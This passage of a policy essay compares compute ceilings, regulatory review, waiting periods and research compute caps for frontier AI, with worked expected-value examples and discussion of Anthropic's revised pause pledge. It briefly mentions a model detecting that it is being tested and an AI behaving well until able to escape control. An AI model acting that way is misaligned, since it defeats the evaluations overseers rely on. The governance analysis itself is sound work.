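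A ceiling avoids the problem by removing the later choice, but only if lawmakers can't easily repeal it. A treaty that both the United States and China must agree to change is harder to escape than a statute, which is harder to escape than a company's own policy. The drawback is that a ceiling that is hard to abandon under pressure is also hard to change when there are good reasons to do so.

### What waiting is worth

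Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a reason to keep choices open in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to irreversibly develop a natural area when people would later learn more about the costs and benefits. They showed that even a risk-neutral decision-maker should then be more reluctant to develop than the expected costs and benefits alone would suggest.

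Publishing a model's weights is a similar decision. Suppose publication would bring a benefit of 5 if the model is safe and a harm of 40 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 10%. Publishing now is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 40 = 0.5 on average, which is better than never publishing. If a year of study would settle whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the benefit by a fifth, to 4, then waiting is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, because the developer would publish only a safe model. If the study would reveal nothing, waiting is worse than publishing now.

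This argument supports holding a model back while people learn about it, but not forbidding it forever. It also depends on how they learn. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay that favours adjustable limits, warns that pausing too early would prevent people from finding out when the critical period is. Much of what developers know about dangerous models comes from building slightly less dangerous ones. The MIRI team hopes that safety research can still advance under a ceiling, and some of it surely can, but nobody knows how much.

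Delay may also cause an irreversible loss. Amodei's main objection to a pause is that an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. If that loss would be permanent, Arrow and Fisher's reasoning applies to both pausing and proceeding, and the choice between them depends on how likely each loss is.

### When a ceiling beats a review

The earlier example with 20 models assumed that a regulator always refuses a model when it finds a danger. Kydland and Prescott's argument is a reason to drop that assumption. Suppose a proposed model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case its release does 100 units of harm. A safe model brings a benefit of 5. A ceiling that forbids the model prevents all the harm, but nine times out of ten it loses the benefit:

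cost of the ceiling = 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

A review prevents harm only if the regulator finds the danger and then acts on it. If d is the chance of finding the danger and a is the chance of acting on it, and the regulator never refuses a safe model, then:

cost of the review = 0.1 × 100 × (1 − d × a) = 10 × (1 − d × a)

With no ceiling and no review, the expected loss is 10. If tests find 80% of dangerous models and the regulator always acts, a review lowers the loss to 2, which is better than the ceiling. If the regulator acts only 60% of the time, the review stops 48% of dangerous models and the loss is 5.2, which is worse than the ceiling. The two are equal when the review stops 55% of dangerous models (d × a = 0.55). With tests that find 80%, the regulator therefore has to act on at least 69% of the dangerous models found for the review to do as well as the ceiling. With tests that find only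 55%, the review matches the ceiling only if the regulator always acts.

The result changes a great deal with the other numbers:

| Change to the example | Cost of the ceiling | Share of dangerous models a review must stop to do better |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | more than 55% |
| Harm is 50 | 4.5 | more than 10% |
| Harm is 1,000 | 4.5 | more than 95.5% |
| Chance of danger is 5% | 4.75 | more than 5% |
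| Chance of danger is 20% | 4 | more than 80% |
| Benefit is 2 | 1.8 | more than 82% |
| Benefit is 10 | 9 | more than 10% |

If the harm is below 45, the ceiling is worse than doing nothing. If it is 1,000, hardly any real testing programme would be good enough.

Wrongful refusals make the review slightly worse. If the regulator also refuses 10% of safe models, the loss under the review rises by 0.45, and the regulator has to stop 59.5% of dangerous models for the review to do better than the ceiling.

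The chance of danger may also depend on the regulator's reputation. Suppose developers expect the regulator to give way often, so they take more risks and the chance of danger rises to 15%. The expected loss under the first review then rises from 5.2 to 7.8. A regulator known for refusing might lower the chance to 5%, and the expected loss under its review would be 1 instead of 2.

Nobody has good figures for d or a, because test results can depend heavily on the scoring and governments have formally reviewed very few models.

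### Formal models of AI regulation

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) considers how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might cause a disaster. Some industries wouldn't be able to stop using the technology after a disaster, so early adoption is partly irreversible. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe. The best policy is therefore to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If potential damage rises in proportion to the productivity gains, a technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly, because more is at stake while people are still learning whether it is safe.

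The policy works only if a technology's dangers tend to become visible early. Suppose people initially think there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology has a 50% chance each year of causing a visible accident. After one year without an accident, their estimate should fall to about 5%. If the yearly chance of an accident is 5%, their estimate should fall only to 9.5%. An AI that behaved well until it was powerful enough to escape control would give even less warning. Acemoglu and Lensman study the use of a technology, so their result has little bearing on dangers during training.

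In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles examine regulatory approval, assuming that developers choose how novel to make an algorithm and that more novel algorithms have less predictable side effects. In their analysis, neither approval nor compulsory testing is enough to produce the best outcome, because developers don't take full account of the harm to others when they decide what to build. If tests are cheap, combining compulsory testing with liability comes close to the best outcome, even when developers can't pay for all the harm. Testing helps most with the largest harms, which Shavell thought liability handles badly. But the result assumes that tests are informative, and they can be much less so if a frontier model detects that it is being tested.

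*Robust Technology Regulation* by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo (2024) comes closest to combining a ceiling with discretion. In its model, a developer privately learns about a technology's harms and benefits and repeatedly decides whether to continue developing it. The regulator doesn't know what the developer might learn, so it chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. That policy leaves development untaxed up to a hard quota and then stops it.

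A developer below the quota can still respond to bad news. The quota is meant to stop a developer who receives a long series of weakly encouraging results and treats each one as a reason to continue. Without it, the harm to the public has no limit in the model. If the regulator also learns over time, the best quota changes with what it learns.

The result depends heavily on the decision to plan for the worst case. A regulator with a reliable idea of what developers will discover could do better with a more tailored policy. Planning for the worst case seems reasonable for AI, because regulators often learn about dangers from the companies. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say what the quota should be, in FLOP or any other unit, so their argument supports having a ceiling more than any particular ceiling.

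### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Companies' safety policies test whether commitments hold in practice. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and pledged to pause if its safeguards weren't adequate for its models. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

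Kydland and Prescott's theory fits the episode fairly well. Promising to pause was easy when Anthropic was small and its models weren't very dangerous, but pausing would mean giving up much more once it had large revenues and close rivals. It was foreseeable in 2023 that competition would be strongest when the pledge was most likely to apply.

The revision also has a reasonable defence. If one company pauses while equally capable rivals continue, the public may gain little safety, and the most careful company loses influence. On this view, Anthropic was right to correct a bad pledge. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the company learned something or gave in to pressure, because Anthropic wrote the pledge, decided that circumstances had changed and then rewrote it.

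Anthropic had revised a promise before. In 2023 it said it would define its fourth safety level by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude 4 Opus under third-level protections without fully defining the fourth level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed its approach in October 2024. It also pointed out that the current policy did define capability thresholds for the fourth level, although the policy lacked the detailed warning tests that the original promise required.

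In 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its own policy, under which it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). Announcing an exception in advance is more honest than discovering one later, but it weakens the commitment. If every company has such a clause, the first to release a high-risk system without safeguards could free all the others to relax their own requirements.

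Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that companies should adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them, as they do with products. He expects mature risk management to take decades if it has to wait for research. This is good advice for choosing tests and safeguards, since nobody knew in 2023 which ones would work, but bad advice for a promise meant to hold when keeping it becomes painful. A company could revise its tests freely but make its promise to pause much harder to change, for example by putting it in a contract or supporting a law that imposes it.

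Anthropic later delayed a training run though no pledge required it to, so discretion doesn't always mean carrying on. But restraint that a company can end whenever it likes gives rivals little assurance. Scientific American reports that Anthropic itself said in June that a lasting pause would require the leading laboratories to take part and to have a credible way to show that they had slowed. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that by November Amodei was arguing that only a law could ensure widespread compliance.

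### A ceiling with licences beneath it

Koh and Sanguanmoo's quota leaves developers free to act as they choose below the ceiling. A cautious government could instead require them to get a licence below the ceiling, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does. How much the licence requirement helps depends on whether the ceiling separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

Suppose one of five models in the worked example is very large and has a 42% chance of being dangerous, while the other four have a 2% chance each, so the average is still 10%. Suppose also that the review stops 48% of dangerous models. The average loss per model is 4.5 if all five are forbidden and 5.2 if all five are reviewed. Forbidding the large one and reviewing the others reduces the loss to 1.4, which is lower than even the perfectly firm regulator achieved. If the ceiling instead forbade one of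 the five at random, the loss would be 5.1. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from putting the ceiling in the right place, which gradually shifts as algorithms improve.

Scheduled revisions may fail to tighten a ceiling if the old number stays in force whenever officials can't agree, as in the draft treaty. Anyone who wants a looser ceiling then only has to block agreement. A law could instead lower the ceiling automatically each year unless the regulator finds evidence against the cut, but it would then forbid harmless models if the regulator were slow to act.

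*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* describes a more gradual scheme that combines a hard cap on a company's total research compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a limit on any single training run. The cap and the limit are for sudden dangers such as loss of control, and the tax is for problems that grow steadily and give society time to adapt. Koh and Sanguanmoo, by contrast, would not tax development below the cap, because they want the developer to respond as fully as possible to what it learns. A tax makes more sense if some harm is certain and only its size is unclear.

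*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with simple rules and leaving more to judgment as regulators become more capable. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a long slowdown. Their simplest option is a temporary pause. Another would require companies to spend perhaps 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on published safety work, with the government adjusting both figures as it measures models' abilities. A third would require companies to do their AI research with models at least nine months old.

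Lifland and colleagues would prefer a ceiling on risk itself, once that is feasible, with outside assessors judging how close each company is to it. Their example is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which adds up to about 11% over a year. Unlike a compute ceiling, a risk ceiling would let a company advance quickly when it had good evidence of safety. It would also give the assessors enormous discretion, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that it is more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

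In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) is more doubtful about assessors. He expects companies to produce complicated arguments that no agreed method can settle, and auditors to approve dangerous models under pressure to continue. He also thinks rivals would find a promise to stop later harder to believe than a slowdown they can already see. But he admits safety cases could also delay development too long, and he still wants risk assessment to inform how fast companies go. Governments could apply the limits he prefers before a reliable science of risk exists.

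### A wait before a model helps to build the next

A waiting period is a fixed rule about time instead of compute or capability. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants a law under which a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and companies could still use the model for safety work.

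The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. AI has helped with parts of this work for years, so a complete ban would also forbid many ordinary uses. A delay avoids having to decide exactly where help becomes dangerous. It also gives evaluators time to find problems before the model can influence its successor, though the law would have to ensure they used that time.

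Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay AI that could fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and Lifland assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A company whose AI assistants are always two months out of date stays roughly two months behind where it would have been, and falls further behind once the assistants do most of the work.

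The assumption about small improvements matters because the proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer could release ten modest upgrades and say that none was significant. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the best one that had already completed its wait, instead of with the previous upgrade.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that this is much shorter than the period Amodei recommends for everyone. Lifland thinks that keeping this wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. He estimates that the six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He suspects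 this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait, though less publicised, may therefore have the larger effect if Anthropic keeps to it.

*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt. Many projects are hard to classify, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

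### A cap on compute for research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. The limit would cover experiments, data preparation, training and the AI assistants that help with these tasks. The company could use the rest to serve customers, monitor for misuse or study safety. In their example, an imaginary company cuts the share for capabilities from 66% to 20% and raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%. Because the chips would keep earning money, the company would have less reason to fight the limit than a requirement to switch them off.

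The company would log every job on its chips, classify the jobs with a mixture of AI and human reviewers, and publish the totals. The proposal's website suggests a report every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says don't improve capabilities. An outside auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean concede that the basic system wouldn't stop determined cheating, such as renting chips elsewhere. They think extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company under a 15% cap could actually be using as much as 21%.

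They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", very fast progress driven by AI research, by a year. Any such estimate depends on how much research slows down when it has less compute. A LessWrong post on takeoff with a tenth of the compute puts the slowdown at about sixfold, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8.

Going from 66% to 15% is a 4.4-fold cut. If the slowdown follows the same curve, progress would take about 3.2 times as long. A six-month burst of progress would then last about 19 months, a delay of about 13 months. At the ends of the interval, the delay would be about 7 or 17 months. This is only a check on whether a year is plausible, and Larsen and Dean say they aren't very confident in any detail of their plan.

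*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also finds a strong link between compute and progress. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of models' time horizons. But the model assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute. This rules out AI continually speeding up its own progress through better software alone. If AI could do that, a compute cap would delay progress less.

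A cap set as a share of computing power also rises as the total grows. If a company's computing power tripled every year, 15% of it would equal 66% of the starting amount after about 16 months. Westover suggests a stricter version that would be much closer to a fixed ceiling, limiting research to 10% of what the company spent on compute at the end of 2026.

The cap involves no judgment about whether a particular model is safe, so it would work better with a review than instead of one. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, rate a cap as about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because the cap slows progress immediately and the wait has longer-term benefits. A waiting period may need the same audits as a cap. Lifland points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a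 Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that without them, a company could use a forbidden model on chips that nobody was monitoring.

| Design | Fixed in advance | Left to later judgment | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling with licences beneath it | maximum compute | every model below the ceiling | no estimate |
| Risk ceiling, from Lifland and colleagues | maximum risk, for example 1% a month | how much risk each company creates | no estimate |
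| Amodei's proposed wait | 60 to 90 days | which models count, and any extension | about 2 months to automated AI research |
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | which work is exempt, as decided by Anthropic | about 2 weeks to automated AI research |
| Larsen and Dean's cap | 15% of compute | which work improves capabilities | about a year to the intelligence explosion |

Larsen and Dean say that a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, and that governments should use it to agree on something more durable, such as the MIRI team's treaty. If they failed to agree, ending the cap could be dangerous, because the company could move chips back from customers and multiply its research compute by 4.4 almost immediately. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes a similar objection to another plan from the AI Futures Project, which would hold back software while countries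 build up huge amounts of compute. However, AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that a restriction leads to faster progress later only if it ends suddenly or someone evades it, and only if developers can then largely catch up. A law could reduce the danger by raising the cap in small steps.

A year's delay is also longer than the American lead over China, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts at six to seven months. But Chinese companies learn a lot from American models, and the article estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. It concludes that limits on inputs such as compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If that is right, American regulators could keep a moderate cap for longer than the six-to-seven-month lead suggests.
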